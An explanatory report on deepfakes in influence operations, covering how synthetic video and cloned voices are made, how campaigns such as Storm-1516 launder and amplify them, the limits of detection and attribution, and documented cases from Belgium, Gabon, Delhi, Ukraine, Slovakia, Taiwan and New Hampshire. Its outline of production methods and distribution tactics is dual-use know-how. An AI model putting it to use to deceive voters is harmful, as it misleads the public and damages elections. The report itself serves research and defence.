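# Deepfakes in influence operations: the documented cases, their effects, and what detection and attribution can establish

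## What a deepfake is and how an influence operation uses one

A deepfake is video or audio generated or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not, or an invented person or event seems real. Synthetic video is a wider term for any video made wholly or partly with AI, including advertisements and films that deceive nobody. Researchers call misleading footage made without AI a cheapfake. Someone can make one by slowing down a speech, cutting a sentence that qualified it, staging a scene with actors, or captioning footage of one war as another.

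An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway political opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Governments, companies, politicians and fringe political groups run them, both at home and abroad. According to its *Threat Report* (2021), Facebook had removed over 150 of these operations since 2017. Since the early 2020s, some operations have used deepfakes, usually alongside older methods such as forged documents and fake news sites.

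### What counts as an influence operation

The definition of an influence operation depends on concealment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes covert operations as deceptive attempts to shape opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions" of those behind them. Similarly, the *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, covers networks in which false identities are central and whose operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. The content of a post cannot show whether the account sharing it belongs to an operation, because real people unwittingly repost material that operations create. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* gives this as the company's reason for looking at accounts.

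The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic arm, uses a broader category, "foreign information manipulation and interference", which covers open state media as well as covert accounts. Of the roughly 3,000 most active channels that EEAS (2026) mapped for the previous year, 9.5% were official or state-controlled. Its totals are therefore based on a different definition from a platform's totals.

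Several other uses of synthetic media fail the concealment test, though tallies of political deepfakes often include them. A campaign advertisement may contain a deepfake and mislead its viewers, but it carries the candidate's name. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024) notes that US presidential primary campaigns had already run such advertisements, and that federal law bars broadcasters from censoring them. Satirists expect the audience to see the joke. Fraudsters who clone a politician to recommend an investment scheme want money, which is why OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists scams separately from covert influence operations.

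Content made for advertising income is harder to separate from influence operations. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, described networks that used American political disputes to draw people to pages full of advertisements or merchandise, and warned that these networks look at first like political operations. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, describe content farms that build an audience for advertising revenue and may then sell it to others as a distribution channel, so a page that began as a business can later carry propaganda to the same followers.

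### How the clips are made

Nearly all current methods rely on neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples. Technical surveys divide the field in slightly different ways. *Deepfake Generation and Detection* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, lists face swapping, reenactment, talking faces and the editing of facial attributes as the main branches. Sorting the methods by what the maker has to supply is more useful for understanding influence operations.

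**Face replacement** puts one person's face on another person's performance and keeps the performer's pose and expression. *Why Fake?* (2026) recounts that early systems paired an encoder with a decoder and needed separate training for each person. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short numerical code for features such as pose and expression. The decoder, trained on pictures of one person, uses that code to rebuild a face in that person's likeness. If the maker encodes a frame of an actor and decodes it with a decoder trained on a politician, the result shows the politician with the actor's expression. Later models such as SimSwap can transfer a face that was absent from their training, so a photograph or two may be enough. The maker still needs someone to act the scene. The method suits false confessions and false witnesses, including witnesses given the face of a real private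 citizen.

Reenactment, a related technique, keeps the target's own face and makes it copy somebody else's movements. Its nickname is "puppetmaster" (*Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection*, 2024). Video, sound or text can drive the movements, according to *Face Deepfakes* (2025).

**Lip-sync** leaves most of a real recording alone and redraws the mouth to fit a new soundtrack. It needs footage of the target and audio of the words the target will appear to say. In Wav2Lip, an influential early model, a second network scores how well lips and sound match, and the generator learns to raise that score. Because the room, clothes and lectern are real, lip-sync suits inserting a few false sentences into a real speech or interview. But a fact-checker who finds the original recording can play the two side by side. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, cited by Odessa Journal, calls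 real footage with synthetic sound or added scenes "partial fakes".

A **voice clone** is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. A model extracts the characteristics of the target's voice from recordings, then generates speech in that voice from any text. Politicians are easy targets because many clean recordings of them are public. A clone can supply the soundtrack for a lip-sync video or stand alone as a "leaked" telephone call. Nobody expects video of a phone call, so the operator doesn't have to fake a face. EEAS reports that in 2025 operators moved from generic AI voiceovers to cloning the voices of particular people.

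An **avatar** is a computer-generated presenter that reads a script. Companies sell avatars as a service, and the customer supplies only the text. The presenter usually doesn't depict a particular person, so no victim comes forward to deny the clip. That makes avatars suitable for fictitious news programmes and for issuing the same bulletin in many languages. The results have often been poor. *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the analysis company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), mentions stiff presenters whose lips and bodies move out of sync.

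**Video from a text description** needs no footage of anyone. Most such systems are diffusion models, which developers train by adding random noise to real clips so that the model learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by the user's description. The method suits events such as an explosion, a queue of refugees or a weeping soldier. Because the video is generated rather than altered, a fact-checker has no original to look for. Makers also combine methods, for example by adding a cloned voice to generated scenes.

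### From the clip to its audience

For a deepfake to be useful to an influence operation, people have to see it and believe it came from someone else. The most detailed public account of how that happens covers Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian campaign that spreads fabricated scandals through fake witnesses, fake news sites and influencers. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, reconstructed 77 of the campaign's operations that took place between August 2023 and March 2025 for a report from its parent body, the SGDSN.

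An influence operation starts with making the clip. Storm-1516's operators forged invoices and press articles, generated voices and faces, and hired amateurs. VIGINUM estimates that recruited people recorded a voiceover, played a whistle-blower or acted in a staged scene in more than half of the operations. The operators were using synthetic tools by February 2024 at the latest. These tools let the supposed witnesses show their faces, which earlier actors had hidden.

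Operators then post the clip under a false identity. In 45 of the 77 operations, a throwaway account posted it first, often in the name of a whistle-blower. Operators had prepared some of these accounts with several weeks of plausible posts, in one case posing as a freelance journalist interested in ecology. At least 18 stories began instead on accounts or sites belonging to CopyCop, a network of fake news outlets run by John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer living in Russia. In at least half of the operations, an outlet abroad, most often in Africa or the Middle East, then published an article repeating the story so that later posts could cite a newspaper. VIGINUM calls this step laundering. Some of these articles were labelled "sponsored", and one outlet, The South African, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about 620 euros.

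Controlled and paid accounts then push the story. In *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab studied 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia. The busiest X account in these campaigns took part in 26 of them, and 93.9% of its posts in 2026 were reposts.

The operators hope that influencers, politicians and news outlets will repeat the story to real audiences. VIGINUM judged that most of this repetition was opportunistic or unwitting, but that operators may have prompted some of it. Even a rebuttal can spread the story. Egypt's interior ministry issued a denial in response to articles in Egyptian newspapers about a murdered journalist who had never existed.

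Synthetic video mainly changes how the clip is made, and the other stages of an operation depend on it very little. *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025) describes a case from September 2024, in which a website posing as a San Francisco television station accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run accident. Its evidence was a paid actor in a wheelchair and some x-rays taken from medical articles, and Microsoft counted millions of views. With an avatar or a replaced face, the operators would not have had to cast or film anyone, but they would still have needed the fake station, the accounts and the willing influencers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found the same imbalance across a range of operations, including Russian and Chinese ones, where AI had made production faster and larger in scale but engagement from genuine users stayed low.

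Influence operations do use other kinds of AI in the later stages, such as language models that rewrite articles for the fake sites and translate posts. Video also makes a story harder to trace. Most video platforms offer no reverse search, as Daepp and colleagues point out, so a fact-checker who receives a clip from a reader often cannot follow it back to the first post.

### Four questions about a suspicious clip

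People can judge whether a clip is synthetic from traces in the picture or sound, an earlier version of the footage, or a trustworthy record from the camera. A detector, software that scores how likely a clip is to be synthetic, can help, but it will sometimes flag genuine footage, an error known as a false positive. Ordinary political knowledge also helps. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she knew a video of an American senator backing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have caused an outcry in the world's press.

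Tool attribution means identifying the tool that made a clip. A watermark, which is a signal the tool placed in the clip, may help, as may Content Credentials, which are signed metadata recording how a file was made and edited. Sometimes an analyst recognises a presenter from a company's catalogue. Graphika concluded in this way that the news anchors in videos from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation known for its volume of low-quality posts, almost certainly came from the British company Synthesia. The videos do not reveal the customer's name, which is in Synthesia's records.

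Actor attribution, the search for the people or the state responsible, depends mostly on evidence outside the clip, such as account records, website registrations, payments, leaked documents and intelligence. It is often only partial. DFRLab showed that groups of fake Armenian news sites had a common origin, but said this technical evidence alone did not tie them to Storm-1516 or to a named operator. Of the 540 incidents that EEAS recorded in 2025, 65% remained unattributed, though they showed signs of coordination with networks linked to Russia or China.

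Views and shares measure exposure at best, not whether a deepfake changed what people believed or did. One Storm-1516 story, about Armenia giving up territory, collected 24.13 million views and an average of 434 engagements per post. Another, about the prime minister's wife, had 7 million views and 751 engagements per post. These figures don't measure how many people believed either story or how many of the viewers were Armenian voters. To measure a clip's effect, researchers need experiments that compare people who saw it with people who did not, or surveys and voting data that can isolate its effect. They also have to look for another harm, the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake.

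An investigation can answer one question firmly and leave another open. In its August 2026 case, which involved text and logos, OpenAI knew which tool was used because it was OpenAI's own ChatGPT. It judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia", but could not determine how they were related to people in Israel who had represented the same institute. It assessed the impact as limited, using the Breakout Scale, which grades an operation by how far it spreads across platforms and into real communities and so still measures reach.

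### Political uses other than deception

Asking who was deceived can also be the wrong way to begin. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan, they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and officials around the January 2024 election. In India, they spoke to a similar group just after that year's election, along with political consultants, influencers and advertisers. Most of the people working against disinformation had expected a large number of deceptive clips attacking candidates, but they saw few. To describe what these people did see, Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the portrayal is flattering.

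| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotes the person** | Soft fake: a candidate's cloned voice sings a song | Auth fake: a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| **Attacks the person** | Deep roast: opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfake: a real speech altered to add controversial statements |

This scheme deliberately defines "deepfake" much more narrowly than common usage, which would include the dubbed speech. The study found journalists and researchers applying the word to everything from non-consensual images to all AI-generated content, so incident trackers mix harmless and approved clips with hostile ones.

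Three other uses fall outside the grid because they need not portray a candidate. "AIPasta" is one message that AI has reworded many times to make a coordinated campaign look like many independent voices. "Precision propaganda" tailors material to a narrow audience, such as one caste or occupation. "AI slop" is low-effort or absurd filler.

The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, which did not require fooling the audience. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, deliberately made a candidate's image cartoonish because people who follow the story "do not care whether the image is real". In Taiwan, the worry was volume. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests.

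Other researchers have suggested that hidden attacks were rare because of the cost and quality of the tools, the difficulty of distribution, or an audience already saturated with falsehoods. Daepp and colleagues give more weight to defamation law, reputation, and the need for a lie to fit what people already find plausible. Creators in India told them they had turned down work for fear of prosecution or of losing later clients, which is good evidence that law and reputation mattered there. The rest of their evidence is thinner, because the team interviewed no creators in Taiwan and conducted its interviews before the past two years of improvement in video tools.

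The explanation also does not fully cover influence operations, a limitation noted in the study. An anonymous account has no reputation to lose, and Indian or Taiwanese defamation law does not reach an operator in another country. The main remaining restraint on a foreign operation's hidden attacks is the need to be plausible, which may be why Storm-1516 puts so much effort into its witnesses and borrowed newspapers.

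## The first documented cases, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and early 2024, journalists and researchers described at least half a dozen clips as the "first" political deepfake, but they meant different things, such as the first from a political party, the first in an Indian election or the first from a state-aligned operation. Several of the clips were not part of influence operations, and one was probably genuine footage. All of them came after a demonstration that BuzzFeed released in April 2018, a warning video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump in words spoken by the comedian Jordan Peele. The software took 56 hours to process the footage, according to ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried*.

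### A Belgian party's Donald Trump, May 2018

On 20 May 2018 sp.a, a social democratic party in Dutch-speaking Belgium, posted a video on Twitter and Facebook in which Donald Trump seemed to tell Belgians to follow his example and leave the Paris climate agreement. Captions at the end asked viewers to sign a petition for stronger climate measures. Schenk (2018) exposed the clip as fake in *Belgian Social Democrat Party Uses Faked Trump Video In Climate Change Campaign*. The fake Trump finishes by saying that climate change is fake, "just like this video", but the sound drops at that moment and the Dutch subtitles have already stopped.

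The party's political director, Jan Cornillie, told Poynter (2018) that the plan was "to use a bad guy to promote a good cause" and that viewers were supposed to notice the fakery. Trump's lips and teeth were visibly smudged. Even so, several of the top commenters on both platforms seemed to take the speech as real, and the party replied to some of them to correct them. When BuzzFeed News' *A Belgian Political Party Is Circulating A Trump Deepfake Video* appeared, the clip had about 20,000 views and the petition had just over 900 of its required 25,000 signatures. By 6 June the clip had more than 100,000 views. Cornillie later said that visits to the petition page had increased.

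The party had posted the clip on its own accounts, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible. No penalty followed. Cornillie argued that the video was legal because the party had declared it a fake.

The safest claim about sp.a is that it was the first party known to have published something it called a deepfake. Poynter called it the first political party to create one, but accounts of how the clip was made conflict. Conner Rousseau, the party's head of social media, told Poynter that he had produced it in a few hours with Adobe After Effects, a general visual effects program. If he used nothing else, the video was closer to a cheapfake. The Guardian reported later in 2018 that the party had commissioned a production studio to use machine learning, which would make the video a deepfake.

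### The Gabonese president's New Year address, January 2019

In Gabon, people suspected that President Ali Bongo's New Year address was a deepfake, though the footage was probably real. Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view while he was treated abroad. The government said little for weeks, released a few photographs and a silent video, and admitted the stroke only in December. Some Gabonese believed he was dead. The address, released on 31 December, was meant to show that he was alive.

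The two-minute video showed Bongo seated in front of a pink backdrop. Critics thought his face looked rigid and his speech differed from earlier appearances. They also counted about 13 blinks, less than half the usual rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in two elections, declared the video a deepfake. According to Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, the local news site Gabon Review was also asking in January whether it was a deepfake. The digital rights group took the case to foreign journalists.

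Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports the views of two sets of specialists, who leaned in opposite directions but would not give a definite verdict. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor, compared the address with other videos of Bongo and said "something doesn't look right". Deeptrace Labs, a company that detects fake video, did not believe it was a deepfake. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who accused the government of hiding Bongo's condition, nevertheless thought the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the changes.

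Later summaries support Essangui's account. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* reports that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery. ADF's *Concern grows as deepfakes spread misinformation* (2023) says independent analysts judged the video likely authentic. A stroke can stiffen the face and alter speech, so the signs that Bongo's critics listed could not distinguish a deepfake from real footage of a sick man.

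A week after the broadcast, on 7 January 2019, soldiers took over state radio and announced a "national restoration council". The government arrested their leader and the coup failed. DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) reported the soldiers' complaint that the address "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. Because they cited the address, it probably contributed to the coup attempt. Many retellings say the deepfake rumour caused the coup attempt, but the soldiers' statement doesn't show that they thought the video was fake, since a genuine video of a visibly ill president would support their complaint at least as well as a forged one.

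Gabon was arguably the first well-known political crisis in which people suspected a deepfake, though not the first in which anyone used one. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Mother Jones that the uncertainty was harmful "whether or not it is real". The case resembles the liar's dividend, which later experiments tried to measure, except that the president's opponents cast the doubt and the president gained nothing from it.

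### Campaign videos in Delhi, February 2020

Just before Delhi voted on 8 February 2020, two 44-second videos of Manoj Tiwari, the local president of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), spread on WhatsApp. He appeared to attack the city's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, in English in one and in Haryanvi, a Hindi dialect common among migrant workers there, in the other. Tiwari had recorded neither speech, and the makers had made both videos from a real one in which he spoke in Hindi about a citizenship law.

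The Ideaz Factory, a political communications firm, described its method in VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020). The firm trained a lip-sync model on Tiwari's speeches and hired a dubbing artist to imitate him reading the new script. Its strategist, Sagar Vishnoi, said the firm's technology could not yet clone a voice well enough.

Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the party's social media in Delhi, told VICE that the clips had gone to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. News outlets have repeated both figures since, although they come only from the party. WhatsApp allowed at most 256 people in a group at the time, so even 5,800 full groups with no overlap would have held fewer than 1.5 million. The rest of the 15 million would have to come from forwarding, which nobody outside WhatsApp could count.

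Hardly anyone noticed that the clips were fake, though a few group members remarked on an odd mouth movement. The public learned of the fakery only on 18 February, ten days after the vote, when VICE published its interviews with the people responsible. VICE had earlier shown the clips to AltNews, an experienced Indian fact-checking site, which could not tell that they were fake.

People often cite Delhi as a case of open use by a party. The party did openly send out its own leader's message, which makes the clips what Daepp and colleagues call an "auth fake", but the clips had no label to show voters that Tiwari hadn't spoken the words. The party's account also changed within days of the VICE article. Bakshi first praised the technology for helping the party "scale campaign efforts like never before". He then said the videos were only a pilot that the party had passed around for feedback.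 On 21 February he told ThePrint that the party was a "victim of this technology", saying that someone had sent it the altered video unasked. That claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier interview, or with his statement that a colleague had asked the makers for an English version.

Vishnoi argued in The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* that the word "deepfake" applies only to malicious content and that this was "merely very good lip sync". He conceded that the clips should have carried a disclaimer.

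The authorities did nothing. A spokesperson for India's Election Commission said she knew of no such issue (Chowdhury 2020, *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond*). Dawn's *BJP shared deepfake video during Delhi elections* noted that Kejriwal's party won 62 of the 70 seats and called the effort unsuccessful. The election result isn't enough to establish that, because nobody knows how Haryanvi speakers would have voted without the clip.

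Chowdhury called the videos the first use of deepfakes in any political campaign, overlooking the Belgian petition. ThePrint's description of them as "the first known use in an Indian election campaign" is easier to defend, although its reporters came across another deepfake during their research, of Kejriwal speaking Punjabi.

### The Zelensky surrender video, March 2022

The makers of the Belgian and Delhi clips were willing to acknowledge the messages as their own, but the next case was an attempt to deceive Ukrainians. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a video of about a minute appeared on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. It seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelensky at a podium, announcing that he had tried to regain the Donbas region and failed, and telling people to lay down their arms and go home to their families.

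No public account identifies the software used to make the clip. Fortune (2022) described a head "planted crudely on a pale, motionless body" and quoted the journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh, who ranked the clip among the worst deepfakes he had seen.

The distribution took more skill than the video. Hackers broke into the channel's website and the news ticker of its live broadcast, where they ran a text version of the surrender. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) recorded that day that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel then shared the video file and that accounts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, amplified it. Taran's *States and disinformation* (2026) reports that the clip collected hundreds of thousands of views before Facebook removed it. Many of those viewers may have come to laugh or seen it in posts that already described it as fake.

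On 2 March the Ukrainian government's Centre for Strategic Communications had warned the public to expect a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering (Mimikama reproduced the post). The day the deepfake appeared, Zelensky filmed a short reply and called the messages a childish provocation. Ukraine 24 confirmed that hackers had attacked it. Meta and YouTube removed the copies they found.

The clip failed, but it is unclear why. It may have been too crude to fool anyone. An expert quoted by the Taiwan FactCheck Center credited the early warning and fast denial more, and thought that even a low-quality fake could do more damage in a place that had neither. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, mentioned both explanations to Fortune and warned against assuming that later attempts would be as badly made.

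Almost everyone blamed Russia or its supporters, some more cautiously than others. NPR (2022) reported at the time that it was not yet clear who had made the deepfake. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) blames "pro-Russian actors", and CyberScoop's *Hacks, leaks and wipers* refers to "suspected Russian attackers". The best technical evidence links the deepfake, the defaced website and the television ticker. According to SiliconIndia's *Impact of Information Operations in Russia-Ukraine Crisis*, the security company Mandiant found that the text on the website matched the text on the ticker, and that the defaced page carried what looked like a screenshot from the deepfake. These links make a single operation likely, but they don't establish who ran it.

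Mandiant also found a wiper, a program that destroys data, on the network of another Ukrainian organisation on the same day. The attackers had set it to run about three hours before Zelensky was due to address the US Congress. Google, which owns Mandiant, treats the two attacks as an example of hacking and propaganda happening together. The timing fits Russian interests, but Google does not say that the same people carried out both.

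The expert quoted by the Taiwanese fact-checkers called the video the most significant deceptive deepfake up to then. It remains the first well-documented deepfake used in wartime to impersonate a head of state and order a surrender, though it was not the first deepfake of the war. Satirical deepfakes of Vladimir Putin were already circulating on TikTok, as was a deepfake of Zelensky calling for unity.

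### Wolf News, late 2022

In late 2022, Graphika analysts tracking Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation they had been exposing since 2019, noticed a new kind of video among its posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The video was branded as the work of Wolf News, an outlet that was almost certainly fictitious. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, is the main account of what they found.

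There were only two videos, each one and a half to three minutes long. In one, a male presenter accused the US government of responding to gun violence with "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric". In the other, a woman stressed that the world economy's recovery depended on cooperation between China and the United States. Most of the production was standard for Spamouflage, including the stock pictures, borrowed news footage and robotic English voiceover. The presenters were new, and so was the branding, a grey and white wolf's-head logo with a slogan about broadcasting "in real time".

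Graphika's analysts first took the presenters for hired actors, because an unrelated operation in Pakistan had paid commercial script readers to present false news reports in 2021. To identify them, the analysts ran reverse image searches on the two faces and found promotional videos that had nothing to do with China, in which the same man and woman spoke English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the man introduced himself as Mr Cruise and added, "And I'm an avatar."

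The analysts then established that all of these promotional videos came from Synthesia, a London company that sells avatars. Both faces were in the catalogue on its website, the woman as "Anna" and the man as "Jason". A report by the news agency AFP, carried by Hong Kong Free Press, noted that the man called himself Alex in the Wolf News clip, a third name for the same face. Graphika concluded that Synthesia's service had "almost certainly" produced the footage, and the company's later response supports this conclusion.

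The method worked because the avatars were stock characters. Any customer could use Jason, so the same avatar had appeared in advertisements across the internet. If an operation paid for a custom avatar or generated a new face for each video, analysts would have no such advertisements to find and would have to rely on traces in the picture or on the company's records.

The face led only to Synthesia. Graphika linked the clips to Spamouflage through the accounts that posted them and their resemblance to the network's earlier work. It did not directly accuse the Chinese government, but called the operation "pro-Chinese" and "state-aligned", which describe whose interests the content serves but not who pays for it. AFP received no immediate comment from China, which had just introduced rules requiring deepfake services to label their output and check their users' real identities. The rules did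 not apply to Synthesia because it is a British company.

The videos failed as propaganda. None of those that Graphika identified had more than 300 views. The scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, and the operation depended on fake accounts to spread the videos. Spamouflage had always had trouble attracting real people, and using deepfake presenters did not change that. Graphika's Jack Stubbs told AFP that deepfakes "are just one tool in an increasingly advanced toolbox."

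The operators could subscribe to Synthesia from $30 a month and make a video in minutes, without having to find actors, pay them and trust them to keep quiet. Graphika expected other operations to buy commercial services for the same reasons, and thought the most effective uses so far combined several tools, such as a language model to write the script and an avatar to read it.

Synthesia's rules already banned political content, and its website promised that staff would screen every video before release, but the screening failed. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, drawing on New York Times reporting, reports that Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive, took full responsibility and banned the customers behind the clips. Four people at the company handled moderation. They could recognise hate speech or nudity fairly easily, but a short script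 about the American economy looks much like the script for any other corporate video unless they know who ordered it.

Graphika claimed only that its analysts had never before seen a state-aligned operation promote video of AI-generated fictitious people. They had already seen operations that used AI-generated still portraits or doctored videos of real people, so the Zelensky clip does not contradict the claim. Popular Science widened the claim to the first state-aligned operation to use "entirely AI-generated" news footage, which is wrong because most of the pictures in the videos were ordinary stock and news material. Another operation may have used an avatar earlier without anyone noticing.

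### The same avatars in Burkina Faso

Within weeks, other people were using the same service. In early 2023, videos circulated in Burkina Faso in which avatars introduced themselves as pan-Africanists and urged support for the new military government, which had seized power the previous September. Synthesia confirmed that its technology had produced the videos, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*, so the tool used is more certain here than in many cases.

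Graphika described the people behind the videos as "unidentified actors". The content alone does little to identify them, since the junta and its supporters at home and abroad would all have had reason to make the videos. Graphika treated the videos as a sign of how fast the tactic was spreading.

Synthetic video about Burkina Faso has since reached a larger audience than Wolf News did. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* examined a speech of more than 25 minutes, almost certainly AI-generated, in which the country's ruler, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, seemed to attack Western media. One copy on Facebook had 626,000 likes. The clip showed a famous man saying things his admirers wanted to hear, which may have contributed more to its popularity than three years of improvements in software. It is unknown whether an influence operation made it.

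### Fake audio before Slovakia's election, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording began to circulate on Telegram and Facebook. It sounded like Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist, discussing how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. In another fake, Šimečka seemed to propose raising the price of beer.

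Šimečka and Denník N, Tódová's newspaper, quickly said that the conversation had never happened, and AFP's fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation in the recording. Nobody has published a full account of how it was made.

The timing made a reply difficult because Slovak law bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, which limited how far parties and broadcasters could publicise a denial. At the time, Meta's rule against manipulated media covered video but did not mention audio. Suspicion fell on Russia, whose foreign intelligence service publicly accused the United States of meddling in the election during the same few days. That accusation is evidence of Russian interest in the result, but not that Russia made the recording. No public investigation has established who did.

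Smer, whose leader Robert Fico had promised to stop military aid to Ukraine, won with 23% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with 18%. Commentators abroad soon asked whether this was the first election decided by a deepfake.

Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik answered that question sceptically in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They pointed to conditions that long predated the clip, above all low trust in institutions and an electorate unusually receptive to pro-Russian messages, which Slovak politicians had helped to spread. These conditions could explain Fico's victory without the deepfake. The clip may still have had an effect, and even a small one might have mattered in a close contest, but the people who say it decided the election have not measured any effect.

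Progressive Slovakia lost after exit polls had put it narrowly ahead, but this is not evidence that the recording changed votes. Exit polls survey people who have already voted, so if the recording had changed their votes, it would have changed their answers too. The gap between the exit polls and the result must have come from something else, such as Smer voters who declined to take part.

### Synthetic media around Taiwan's election, January 2024

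Before Taiwan's presidential election on 13 January 2024, officials and fact-checkers prepared for large numbers of Chinese deepfakes. Most of those Daepp and colleagues interviewed saw fewer than they had expected, but there were several documented cases.

The best known involved Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, who had dropped out of the race in November. On election day an audio clip appeared on YouTube in which Gou seemed to endorse another candidate, though he had made no such statement. Microsoft's threat analysts, in *Same Targets, New Playbooks* (2024), judged that the voice was probably AI-generated and named Spamouflage, which they call Storm-1376, as the group that posted it. YouTube removed the clip before many people had heard it.

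The same operation used AI-generated news presenters again, as it had with Wolf News. Microsoft found them making personal accusations against Lai Ching-te, the ruling party's candidate, including that he had fathered children outside marriage. Some presenters came from CapCut, an editing app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Avatars also read out passages from *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, an anonymous e-book of some 300 pages full of sexual and financial allegations about the outgoing president. Hardly anyone was likely to read the book, and researchers at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese organisation that studies Chinese influence, suspected that its purpose was to supply scripts for the videos.

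Lai won with 40% of the vote. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Microsoft's claim, like Graphika's, covers only what the company itself observed. The two claims are compatible because the Wolf News videos of 2022 did not target an election. Microsoft also states its attribution more firmly than its public evidence supports, since the report omits most of the account data that outsiders would need to check it.

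### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire, January 2024

Eight days later, on 21 January, thousands of people in New Hampshire received an automated phone call in a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. It opened with one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and advised Democrats to save their votes for November instead of taking part in the presidential primary two days later. People who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

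The call appeared to come from the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former head of the state's Democratic Party who was campaigning for Biden. Recipients therefore rang Sullivan to complain, which exposed the deception. The state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day and later estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls had gone out. Investigators used phone records to trace the calls through Lingo Telecom, which had carried them, to a Texas company called Life Corporation. Pindrop, a voice-fraud analysis company, separately concluded that the voice was made with ElevenLabs software.

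Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, then came forward and told NBC News that he had cloned the voice in under 20 minutes for about $1. He said that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150 and that he had not known what the recording was for. Kramer, who had been working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, admitted commissioning it. Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of the call. Kramer said that for $500 he had got "about $5 million worth of action", and that he had acted alone to alert the country to the dangers of AI.

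Regulators moved faster here than in any of the earlier cases. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law against artificial voices in robocalls covered AI-generated ones. It fined Kramer $6 million that September, and Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer's fine was for faking the caller's number, which would have been the same offence if a human impressionist had voiced the call. He said he would not pay. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had refused to recognise it. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025.

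Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate. The robocall is the first known use of a cloned voice to discourage voting in an American presidential contest. It is also the only covert case here in which the public knows who ordered the fake, who made it, with what tool and at what price.

### How far these cases can be taken

A good case report can establish that a clip existed, that it was false, how it spread and sometimes who was behind it. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sets out degrees of precision for attribution. An investigator may be able to identify only the country where the operators are based. With better evidence, the investigator can name an organisation, then show that it was acting for a government, and finally name the individuals and the authority they worked under. Investigators in the New Hampshire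 case could identify individuals because they had phone records and a confession. Wolf News has been attributed only to a network that favours a state, and the Slovak recording has not been publicly attributed even to a country.

These cases are very weak evidence of how common deepfakes were, because of how they became known. The Delhi videos are on record because their makers gave an interview. Graphika found Wolf News because it was already watching the accounts. Sullivan heard about the robocall because Kramer had used her number. The list would not include a well-made clip that nobody denied or boasted about, or a clumsy one that nobody reported. The first cases also attracted attention because they were new. In February 2023, two videos received worldwide coverage although each had fewer than 300 views. The fiftieth such pair would not have received that coverage.

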